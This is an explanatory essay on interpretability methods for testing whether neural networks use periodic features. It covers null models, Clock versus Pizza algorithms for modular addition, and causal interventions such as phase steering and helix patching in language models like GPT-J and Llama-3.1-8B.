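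They then simulated neurons whose bumps of activity had the same shape but random heights, with a delay of 1 millisecond from each neuron to the next. jPCA returned noise when the sequence started at the same time in every condition, and circles when it started later in some conditions than in others. By default, jPCA first subtracts the average over all conditions, which removes a sequence that all the conditions share. Lebedev and colleagues treat the noise as a technical failure, but a defender of jPCA could say that it was the correct result, since no other pattern was left. The circles that appeared with different starting times are harder to defend, because real movements don't all begin at the same moment.

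Defenders of the rotations meanwhile improved their null models. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* reports that Churchland and colleagues' original shuffles failed to screen out trivial rotations, and that later shuffles damaged the data too much to be informative. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed generating artificial data that match the real data's averages and its correlations across time, neurons and conditions, but are otherwise as random as possible. As *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains, a rotation counts as surprising only if it is stronger in the real data than these simpler features would produce. The reaching data passed this test.

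A test can fail because there is too little data. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations were significant in the full set of neurons, but not when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle recordings.

Other evidence for the dynamical view doesn't depend on how the rotation looks. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, co-written by Churchland and Cunningham, measured whether responses are simpler when compared across neurons or across conditions. Recordings from the motor cortex were simpler across conditions, and among existing models only the dynamical ones shared this property. In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a rotation in the brain activity of resting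 mice. The phase of the rotation when a randomly timed cue arrived predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. A shared cause, such as alertness, could still drive both the phase and the response.

Elsayed and Cunningham's null model would be the wrong one for Fourier spikes in number embeddings. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* gives the formulas for the correlations that it preserves. With numbers in place of time, they include the inner products $e(m)\cdot e(n)$ between the embeddings of every pair of numbers. But the power at frequency $\nu$ depends on nothing else:

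$$|F_\nu|^2 = \frac1N \sum_{m,n} \cos\big(2\pi\nu(m-n)\big)\; e(m)\cdot e(n).$$

The artificial embeddings would have the same spikes as the real ones, on average, so a spike could never count as surprising. The method suits claims about how neurons and conditions combine to form a rotation, but testing a claim about a period requires a null model without that period.

### Repeating the search on random networks

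*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research should use such tests routinely. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond. They had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once.

The paper recommends running the full analysis on $B$ null datasets, for example $B$ copies of the network with random weights, and computing

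$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 null datasets, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. In a search for circles, the result being tested should be the best outcome of the entire search over layers, components and periods, and the same search should be repeated on every null dataset. This corrects for the multiple comparisons. A researcher who instead tested 500 periods separately and divided the 5% threshold by 500 would need at least 9,999 null datasets.

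In an experiment with BERT, an older Google language model, linear probes at every layer distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance. But probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies did so well that no trained layer was significantly better. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and still accounted for about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was statistically clear by the end of the model.

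Most of the geography was therefore in the embeddings before any layer had processed them. The same is likely to be true of the months, so a ring in layer 10 may simply be left over from the embedding. Each null model tests for something different:

| Null data | What they keep | What a stronger pattern in the real model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The vectors | The vectors reflect the order in some way |
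| Red noise | Smoothness | The peak isn't a result of smoothness |
| Untrained network | The architecture | Training produced the pattern |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The embeddings | The trained layers strengthened the pattern |
| Vectors built from word counts | Word statistics | The pattern goes beyond word statistics |

The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This can't test whether a ring in a PCA plot is spurious, because a rotation preserves all distances and therefore the ring.

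The recommendations don't apply to exploratory work, and researchers can look through hundreds of plots for ideas. But they can't confirm a ring with the same plot they found it in, so they need to test it on another model or on tokens they didn't use in the search.

### Circles against arcs and lines

A ring can fit better than every null model and still fit worse than some other shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares several shapes on the same activations. In its date task, a prompt describes three people who did something on different dates, and the model has to name the person who did it first. For each shape, the researchers place every date on it and fit a linear map from the activations to those positions. On held-out examples, they measure the stress, which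 is the squared error in the distances between points, divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. They report its negative logarithm, so a higher score means a better fit.

For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27, a semicircle 2.15, a straight line 1.85 and separate clusters 0.46. The circle scored only slightly higher than the semicircle, even though a semicircle puts January 1 and December 31 as far apart as possible. The margin is small because the score averages over all pairs of dates. Past half a year, dates get closer again on a circle but keep getting farther apart on a semicircle, and only a quarter of all pairs are that far apart. Checking directly whether late December lies near early January would be more decisive.

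In repeated cross-validation, the best shape usually wasn't significantly better than those ranked second to fourth. Tiblias and colleagues then drew 500 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the same data), after which the best shape was significantly better in every task but one. The exception had only two labels, cold and warm months, and two clusters fit any shape that keeps them apart, just as seven points in six dimensions fit any circle. I put little weight on the added significance, because more resampling makes the averages more precise without adding data.

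A winning shape may also fit badly. For times of day in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the circle scored higher than every other shape, but only 0.07 higher than it did with shuffled labels. For dates in the same model, that margin was about 2.1. The comparison also depends on which values a researcher includes. Tiblias and colleagues found that models space durations logarithmically, but warn that the durations in their prompts were spaced the same way.

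### Tight rings in models that guess

These controls all compare a model's activations with other data or other shapes. None of them changes an activation and measures the effect on the model's answer, so they can't show whether the model uses the ring.

Tiblias and colleagues found rings in models that couldn't do the task. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did no better than guessing among the three names, yet its ring of dates scored 2.86, compared with 2.27 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which did much better than chance. (They analyzed only prompts that each model had answered correctly, but a model that guesses gets a third of them right by luck.) Across their three main models, the fit of the shapes did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Among only the three Llama models that performed above chance, the correlation was about 0.5. That might mean that better geometry helps models that have learned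 to use it, but the correlation was found by choosing which models to include.

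## How can a toy model mislead a search in a larger network?

Small networks can learn the same addition task and form the same circles in their embeddings, yet add in different ways. A researcher who finds a ring in a language model therefore can't conclude from small networks alone that the model uses the Clock algorithm.

### Two ways to add on one circle

Zhong and colleagues compared one-layer transformers with ordinary attention, which can weight the inputs differently each time, to ones with constant attention, which can only add the two inputs before passing them to the MLP. Both kinds usually arranged the numbers on circles. In a typical network of each kind, the leading components of the embedding were almost perfect waves.

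They concluded that the ordinary-attention network used the Clock algorithm and the constant-attention network used Pizza. The Clock adds the two angles, whereas Pizza averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This gives half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. The MLP can do that without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and a pair of neurons can compute an absolute value. On each circle, a candidate answer $c$ then gets the score

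$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

On a 12-hour clock, with 30 degrees to the hour, the right answers score as follows:

| Sum | Average of the two points | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4 = 6 | 90°, 0.87 from the center | 1 | 0.87 |
| 7 + 11 = 6 | 270°, 0.5 from the center | 1 | 0.5 |
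| 0 + 6 = 6 | at the center | 1 | 0 |
| 3 + 9 = 0 | at the center | 1 | 0 |

Doubling either 90 or 270 degrees gives 180 degrees, or six o'clock. The last two sums have different answers but the same average, so a Pizza network needs other circles to distinguish them. With enough circles, both algorithms can answer every question correctly, and neither accuracy nor a plot of the embeddings can show which one a network uses.

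### Measurements that separate Clock from Pizza

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on $a-b$, so Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio is near 0 if the difference determines the score and near 1 if it hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

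They also compared gradients, which show how a score responds to a small change in an input's embedding. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect, and the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 1. The Clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. For the exact Clock formula, the angle between the gradients is $w_k(a-b)$, and their similarity averages 0 over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 99%, close to the Pizza prediction. The ordinary network scored 33%, which rules out a pure Pizza but is also well above the 0 expected from an exact Clock.

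### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, a supposed Clock and a supposed Pizza. In both, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance for a single frequency, and the points filled a disc, as averaging predicts. Across 703 trained networks of each kind, the neurons' phases had nearly the same distribution. They conclude that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice.

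That conclusion may be too strong. The same paper reports a large difference in gradient symmetry between the two groups, although some networks overlap. Nanda and colleagues' original network doesn't look like a pure Pizza either. In a pure Pizza, the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ would explain only 81% of the variance in the directions that the output weights use, but Nanda and colleagues found 93 to 98%. Many of these networks are probably somewhere between the two formulas.

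*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem guarantees that a digit can be recovered from its remainders on division by 2 and 5. A network could likewise find a sum by working out the sum's remainder for each divisor and picking the one number that has all those remainders.

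A prime modulus such as 59 has no suitable divisors. But each frequency still gives high scores to a group of answers near the peak of its wave, and only the correct answer is near the peak at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues' formula implies that six chosen at random have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a lead over every other answer of more than a tenth of the correct answer's score.

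On this view, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one method, and the disagreement is partly about how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. This restores some hope that findings from one network will apply to others. However, the abstract description is very permissive. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neurons that follow sine waves satisfy their central theorem. Unlike the Pizza formula, the description doesn't predict that a network will struggle when its inputs are opposite each other on a circle, so researchers still need the more detailed account to predict what an intervention will do.

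### Two readings of the same permutation network

A dispute over a related task shows that even causal evidence can fit two algorithms. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one and then the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form a group, as do the hours of a clock under addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the Clock to this task. Representation theory assigns each rearrangement $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining rearrangements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In the clock's case, the matrices are rotations. They proposed that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

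$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is largest when $c = ab$.

The evidence mostly followed the pattern of the earlier work on modular addition. Traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs, and removing the rest did no harm. The embeddings used only the 17 dimensions that those two representations need. Deleting the larger representation's $\rho(ab)$ directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

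Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that the inputs to most neurons took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the object in one given position to another given position.

Suppose a neuron tests whether doing $b$ and then $a$ moves the first object to position 5. It adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of the five positions $b$ moves the object to. It then subtracts the number for the position whose object $a$ moves to position 5. If $b$ moves the first object to position 2 and $a$ moves it from there to position 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If $a$ instead moves the object in position 3 to position 5, the total is 2 − 0 = 2. A nonzero total rules out every answer that moves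 the first object to position 5, and with enough of these neurons, only one answer remains.

For the larger of the two representations, the two accounts predict the same output scores, apart from a constant difference of 1. The trace of $\rho(g)$ is the number of objects that $g$ leaves in place, minus 1, so the matrix account scores a candidate by the number of objects it moves to the same positions as $ab$ does, minus 1. The coset account counts the cosets that the candidate shares with $ab$, which is the same number without the 1 subtracted. A candidate that agrees with $ab$ on three objects scores 2 on the matrix account and 3 on the coset account. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change how the candidates compare, so the outputs can't show which account is right.

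Stander and colleagues therefore looked for evidence inside the network. The neurons in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so a single neuron can't distinguish a negative total from zero. In the coset account, what matters is only whether the total is zero, so replacing this rule with the absolute value should help. The replacement lowered the loss further, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Flipping the sign of both inputs to the neurons did no harm, but flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero.

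### What accuracy bounds could settle

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve the dispute by turning each explanation into a proof. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealized ones. If the idealized network scores the right answer above the others by more than that difference, the real network must also be correct. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation should make the calculation faster than trying every input.

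The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for all 100 networks trained on the five-object task. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They propose that the matrices permute a small set of evenly spaced points, and that each neuron compares where the two inputs send a pair of those points. They prove that a neuron's weights fit this description exactly when they fit both of the earlier ones. Each earlier team had therefore described single neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

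| Evidence | Can it separate matrices from cosets? |
|---|---|
| Outputs follow the trace | No, both accounts predict it |
| Weights use few representations | No, cosets can produce this too |
| Deleting those directions ruins accuracy | No, it shows that they matter but not what they do |
| Neuron inputs are constant on cosets | Partly, since the matrix account doesn't predict it |
| Absolute value and sign flips | Less than it seemed |
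| Accuracy bounds | A tight bound is strong support, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation |

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where the coset explanation can't hold and got similar results, so the interventions are weaker evidence than they seemed. They also acknowledge that a bound of 0% may only mean that the conversion into a proof was too pessimistic, and that their own explanation also gave 0% for about half the networks.

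Later theory favors their account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training drives each neuron to a single representation and to matrices of rank one, the simplest kind. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) points out that the matrices in its own solutions have rank one, which is essentially Wu and colleagues' main claim. But He, Wang and colleagues' proof is for neurons that square their inputs, and the neurons in the disputed networks didn't.

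### How an expected algorithm gets confirmed

It is much easier to find an expected algorithm in a language model than in these tiny networks, whether or not it is there.

A toy model can lead researchers to test a larger network only for the period they expect. Naming a period in advance protects against chance peaks, but testing only that period misses every mechanism that uses another period or none. Such a narrow search can miss a lot even in toy models. Zhong and colleagues limited their main comparison to networks with nearly perfect circles, and only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers qualified. What the others do is largely unknown. Stander and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each neuron against all 156 subgroups of the group of permutations of five objects. A researcher studying a language model can test the named period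 strictly and still publish the whole spectrum as exploratory work.

The choice of inputs can also exclude the cases where rival algorithms differ. On the slowest circle modulo 59, the Clock and Pizza scores are within 4% of each other whenever the two inputs differ by 5 or less, so a study limited to such pairs would probably miss the difference. A researcher who copies the toy task in a language model will prefer numbers that are single tokens and sums with little carrying. Calendar questions that don't run past December can't distinguish ordinary addition from addition on a circle, because both give the same answer.

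A partial fit can look like confirmation if researchers put the unexplained variance down to noise, but it means little without knowing how well a rival hypothesis fits. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the constant-attention network, the Clock formula explained 75% of the variance in its outputs, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. Even a perfect Pizza network would score about 80% for the Clock on their measure, so a score of 75% is roughly what we should expect if the Clock hypothesis is wrong.

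The part of the behavior that a hypothesis doesn't explain may also go unmeasured. In the neurons that handled the larger representation, Chughtai and colleagues found that the matrix product accounted for 11.3% of the variance and that 12.1% fit none of their terms. They deleted the unexplained part without hurting performance, but they didn't work out how the neurons multiply the matrices, the step that Stander and colleagues disputed. Similarly, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step without explaining how the MLP produces its outputs. They listed those outputs for every input, which nobody can do for a language model.

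### In defense of toy models

Toy models are still a reasonable place to start. The Clock formula is precise enough to be proved wrong, and Zhong and colleagues found Pizza by noticing that a network violated it. Similarly, McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem whenever the modulus has divisors, and early results agreed. But the networks often learned just one frequency that matched a divisor, alongside others that didn't, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. A vaguer hypothesis would have fit these observations, so researchers would have learned nothing from them.

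Toy models also help researchers decide where to look. Someone studying an embedding with thousands of coordinates wouldn't think to apply a Fourier transform unless they were already thinking about waves. The work on modular addition came before the discovery of periodic features in GPT-2-XL, the questions about weekdays, and the later claim that language models add with a Clock. The periodic features are real, though their role is in doubt in some cases.

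A toy model can mislead a search when researchers use it both to form a hypothesis and to judge the evidence for it. Circles in toy networks can justify looking for one in a language model, but not a conclusion about what the language model does with it, because even toy networks use their circles in different ways.

### Naming the rivals first

A researcher can reduce the bias by writing down several hypotheses before the experiment, each with a prediction that the others don't share. Suppose a language model adds two numbers, and its number vectors contain a circle of period 10, on which a number's position gives its last digit. At least four hypotheses are worth listing:

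| Hypothesis | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Clock | With only this circle available, confidence in the last digit doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs' last digits are |
| Pizza | With only this circle available, confidence is lowest when the last digits differ by 5 |
| Many neurons that each recognize a simple pattern in the inputs | Removing a group of neurons mainly harms the sums that match their patterns |
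| A leftover of text statistics | Changing the circle leaves the answers alone |

All four are compatible with the circle, so finding it doesn't favor any of them. Writing the list makes this obvious before anyone is attached to a result, and also shows which inputs the experiment needs, such as plenty of pairs whose last digits differ by 5.

When a hypothesis passes a test, other hypotheses may pass it too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an experiment in a setting small enough to list all the candidate explanations. Several incompatible algorithms each predicted the effects of patching perfectly. The useful experiments are therefore those for which the listed hypotheses predict different results, even if another experiment would give the preferred hypothesis a higher score.

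Researchers should also choose the analysis in advance. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the components behind one language task, using thousands of combinations of settings from published code. Pairs of combinations led to different summary claims 73% of the time. The most common claim was that the behavior is distributed across early layers, and the second most common was that it is located in a few parts of the late layers. With that much freedom, someone who expects a particular answer has a good chance of finding settings that give it. Mahale had registered the decision rules before the main run and had written two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. One registered prediction failed, and the paper reports this.

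The list of hypotheses can still leave out the right one. In the dispute over rearrangements, neither of the first two accounts was complete, but comparing only those two would still have meant choosing one. The researcher should therefore allow "none of these" as a result and decide beforehand how much of the model's behavior a hypothesis must explain to be accepted.

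## Which interventions show that a network uses a periodic feature?

The four hypotheses about a period-10 circle predict different results when someone changes the circle, so a researcher has to change it to tell them apart. The crudest test is to delete the circle. A researcher can also move a number to a new position on the circle, swap the positions of two inputs, or trace the weights that write and read it. A spurious circle is less likely to pass each test than the one before it.

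### Removing the feature

Deleting a circle tests whether the model needs it at all, or whether it is an unused leftover of word statistics.

If accuracy falls after the periodic plane is deleted, the period may still have nothing to do with it, because deleting any large part of an activation can do damage. Deleting a random plane is too weak a control. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random plane holds about 0.05% of an activation's squared length on average, and deleting it changes almost nothing. A random edit is a fair control only if it moves the activation as far as deleting the periodic plane does. Deleting the two leading principal components is a stricter control, since no other plane holds more variance. The most specific control is to delete a plane fitted at a wrong period, such as 7.

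Zhou and colleagues removed whole bands of frequencies from GPT-2-XL. They first fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. The model's output weights $W^U$ turn a vector into one score for each number from 0 to 520, and a Fourier matrix $F$ turns those scores into waves. The filter replaced each attention or MLP output with the nearest vector $y$ for which

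$$B F W^U y = 0,$$

where $B$ selects the waves to delete. They counted periods of about 10.4 or less as high frequencies, which includes 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. The filters reduced accuracy as follows:

| Modules filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When Zhou and colleagues removed low frequencies from the MLPs, the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, so the last digit was still right. Removing high frequencies from the attention modules gave wrong answers that were off by less than 6, so they were still about the right size. When they kept only the period-2 wave, the answers were correctly odd or even 99.6% of the time.

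The paper doesn't report a control that deletes equally many random directions. The high-frequency filter removes about 420 of the stream's 1,600 dimensions from each output, so the errors could come from general damage. But the results are evidence against that. In the MLPs, the high-frequency filter deletes about four times as many directions as the low-frequency filter and does far less harm. General damage also wouldn't preserve the last digit in one case and the approximate size in the other.

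The filter selects directions by their effect on the output scores, so the experiment is better evidence of what the answers consist of than of how the model computes them. Addition also doesn't require periodic features. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy without periodic features, and its answers were never off by more than 2.

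The experiment with pretrained embeddings, which raised GPT-2 small's accuracy from 54% to 100%, needs a similar control. Someone could delete the planes with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 from those embeddings before freezing them and, in a separate run, delete planes with other periods instead. If the gain comes from those four periods, only the first deletion should undo it.

Deleting a circle by setting both coordinates to zero, or to their average over a full cycle, also puts every number at the center, where no number normally lies. The model may then fail just because its later layers can't handle such an unusual input.

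### Writing a new phase

Moving a number to another point on the circle avoids this problem and tests a more specific prediction. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ lies at $360n/T$ degrees. To change a sum from 7 to 6, a researcher moves the sum from 180° to 0° at period 2, from 144° to 72° at period 5, and from 252° to 216° at period 10. If the model uses these angles to determine the sum, it should now answer as if the sum were 6.

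Feucht and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes on addition problems to read the cosine and sine of the sum at each period. They then changed the activation $h$ to

$$\tilde h = h + \sum_T \Big[ (\alpha r_T \cos\theta_T - \hat c_T)\, w^{\cos}_T + (\alpha r_T \sin\theta_T - \hat s_T)\, w^{\sin}_T \Big].$$

Here $\hat c_T$ and $\hat s_T$ are the current probe readings, $r_T$ is their distance from the center, $\theta_T$ is the new angle, and the $w$'s are the probe directions scaled to length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the number keeps its original distance from the center. For example, at period 5 and radius 1, 7 is at (−0.81, 0.59) and 6 is at (0.31, 0.95), so moving 7 to 6 adds 1.12 in the cosine direction and 0.36 in the sine direction.

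The method also worked on questions the probes had never seen. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, and changing it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers followed the target on average across all the month questions, but the results varied by question. The edit worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The edit also needed $\alpha = 10$.

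Getting the network to give the answer that the new angles predict is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because just damaging the network wouldn't reliably produce that answer. Edits this large need two controls, an equally long edit in a random plane and one at a wrong period. Feucht and colleagues don't report either for this experiment.

Writing 6 at every period has another weakness, because it makes the activation resemble that of an ordinary 6. A model that stored each number as a separate cluster and didn't use angles might also answer 6. A sharper test changes one period and leaves the others alone.

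Suppose a network represents the last digit of a sum using only features with periods 2 and 5. For a sum ending in 7, the period-2 feature encodes that the sum is odd, and the period-5 feature encodes its remainder modulo 5, which is 2, as an angle of 144°. If we rotate the period-5 feature one step to 216° and leave the period-2 feature alone, the remainder becomes 3 and the sum is still odd, so the answer should end in 3. If the edit simply added one to the sum, the answer would end in 8.

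If a period-10 circle also carries the digit, it still indicates 7. We can score each digit by adding its cosines, with equal weights, as in the toy networks:

| Final digit | Periods 2 and 5 only | Periods 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1.31 | 1.62 |

With the third circle included, 7 scores highest. For 3 to score higher, period 5 would need more than 2.6 times the weight of each of the other periods. The experiment therefore also tests whether the researcher's list of periods is complete. Feucht and colleagues changed all their chosen periods together, so their results can't show whether their list is complete.

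### Exchanging a subspace between inputs

A researcher who writes an angle into an activation must also choose how strongly to write it. Copying values from a real run avoids that choice but requires knowing which part of the activation to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for that part.

Suppose the hypothesis is that some subspace holds the first number in a sum. Take the original prompt 12 + 5 and the counterfactual prompt 30 + 21. Copying only the first number across should make the model answer 30 + 5 = 35. DAS learns a matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1 and patches the original activation $h_o$ with the counterfactual one $h_c$:

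$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o).$$

This intervention replaces only the part of the activation inside the subspace. Training adjusts $R$ over many pairs of prompts to make the predicted answers as likely as possible, without changing the model's weights. The interchange accuracy is the proportion of test pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS on 3,584 pairs of addition problems and tested it on 512 others. After the MLP in layer 18, a 16-dimensional subspace held the sum, with an interchange accuracy of 96.6%. Just before that MLP, the best subspaces for the two input numbers reached only 62% and 64%, possibly because the model had already partly combined the numbers.

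A high score on new pairs shows that the subspace carries the right information in a form that later layers use. But DAS picks the subspace that works best, so the researcher should compare it with a random subspace and a PCA subspace of the same dimension, and repeat the search on an untrained network. A score that holds up against these comparisons still doesn't show that the feature is periodic, because sixteen dimensions could hold several circles, a bent line or many separate clusters.

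### Patching in a helix

To test the shape itself, a researcher can replace an activation with one calculated from a formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They studied three models but concentrated on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that gets 80.5% of these sums right. They modeled the activation for a number $a$ as

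$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

with a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods, which makes nine functions in all. The matrix $C$ comes from linear regression. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalized helix.

They ran the model on a different sum, $a'+b$, and replaced the activation for $a'$ with the formula's vector for $a$. They then measured how much this raised the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the correct answer to $a+b$. For comparison, they patched in the real activation, its first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives each method's average gain at its best layer, as a percentage of the gain from the real activation:

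| Task | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a-23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

On addition, the helix recovered more of the effect than PCA did. It also used one function fewer in practice, because the sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number. The percentages for $a$ modulo 2 are less informative, since even the real activation raised the logit by only 0.98 on that task, compared with 8.34 on addition.

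These comparisons rule out several artifacts. Smoothness can't explain the helix's success, because the polynomial is also smooth, but not periodic, and it recovered only 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which shows that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. The helix still beat PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it by patching on the other 20%. Deleting the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire activation.

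The missing control is a helix with the wrong periods, such as 3, 7, 9 and 90. It would be most useful for testing period 100, which was included partly because we write numbers in base 10, since a wave that slow is hard to tell from a smooth trend over the numbers from 0 to 99. The spike at period 2 appeared in the spectrum of 360 numbers but not in that of 361, because the transform of an odd number of items has no frequency of exactly ½. For period 2, the patching results and the neurons gave better evidence than the spectrum.

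The straight part of the helix alone wouldn't be accurate enough to add numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number. Adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations also contain useful structure that the helix leaves out. An experiment limited to addition and subtraction would not have shown this.

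### Following the weights

Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked for the parts of GPT-J that carry out the calculation. They patched each component and separated its direct effect on the output from its effect through later components.

They found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for $a+b$, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the *sum* worked better in patching than 27 principal components. As in the toy network, this is stronger evidence that the model uses a periodic feature than a periodic pattern in the inputs, which word statistics could explain.

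About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 preserved about three-quarters of their performance. The neurons therefore respond to the angles roughly as the proposal requires.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a small set of neurons is used for both ordinary addition and the calendar questions. To find where these neurons write, Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the planes for every period from 2 to 150. Each neuron wrote to the plane whose period matched that of its own activity. This comparison across periods provides the wrong-period control missing from their steering experiment.

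Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J's MLPs carry out the central step by multiplying cosines and sines, as in the toy network, but they couldn't isolate that computation. Their evidence doesn't establish that GPT-J uses a Clock, because a Pizza or a large set of neurons that each recognize a simple pattern could also produce waves in $a+b$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect than in GPT-J, and the researchers think that model probably uses a modified method.

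When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. The low answers were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead suspect the step that turns the helix into an answer, since the model's scores also rise at numbers 10 away from the right one. Zhou and colleagues found that errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always multiples of 10. This fits a periodic code, but any method that works out the last digit separately could make the same errors.

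### Patches that open a dormant pathway

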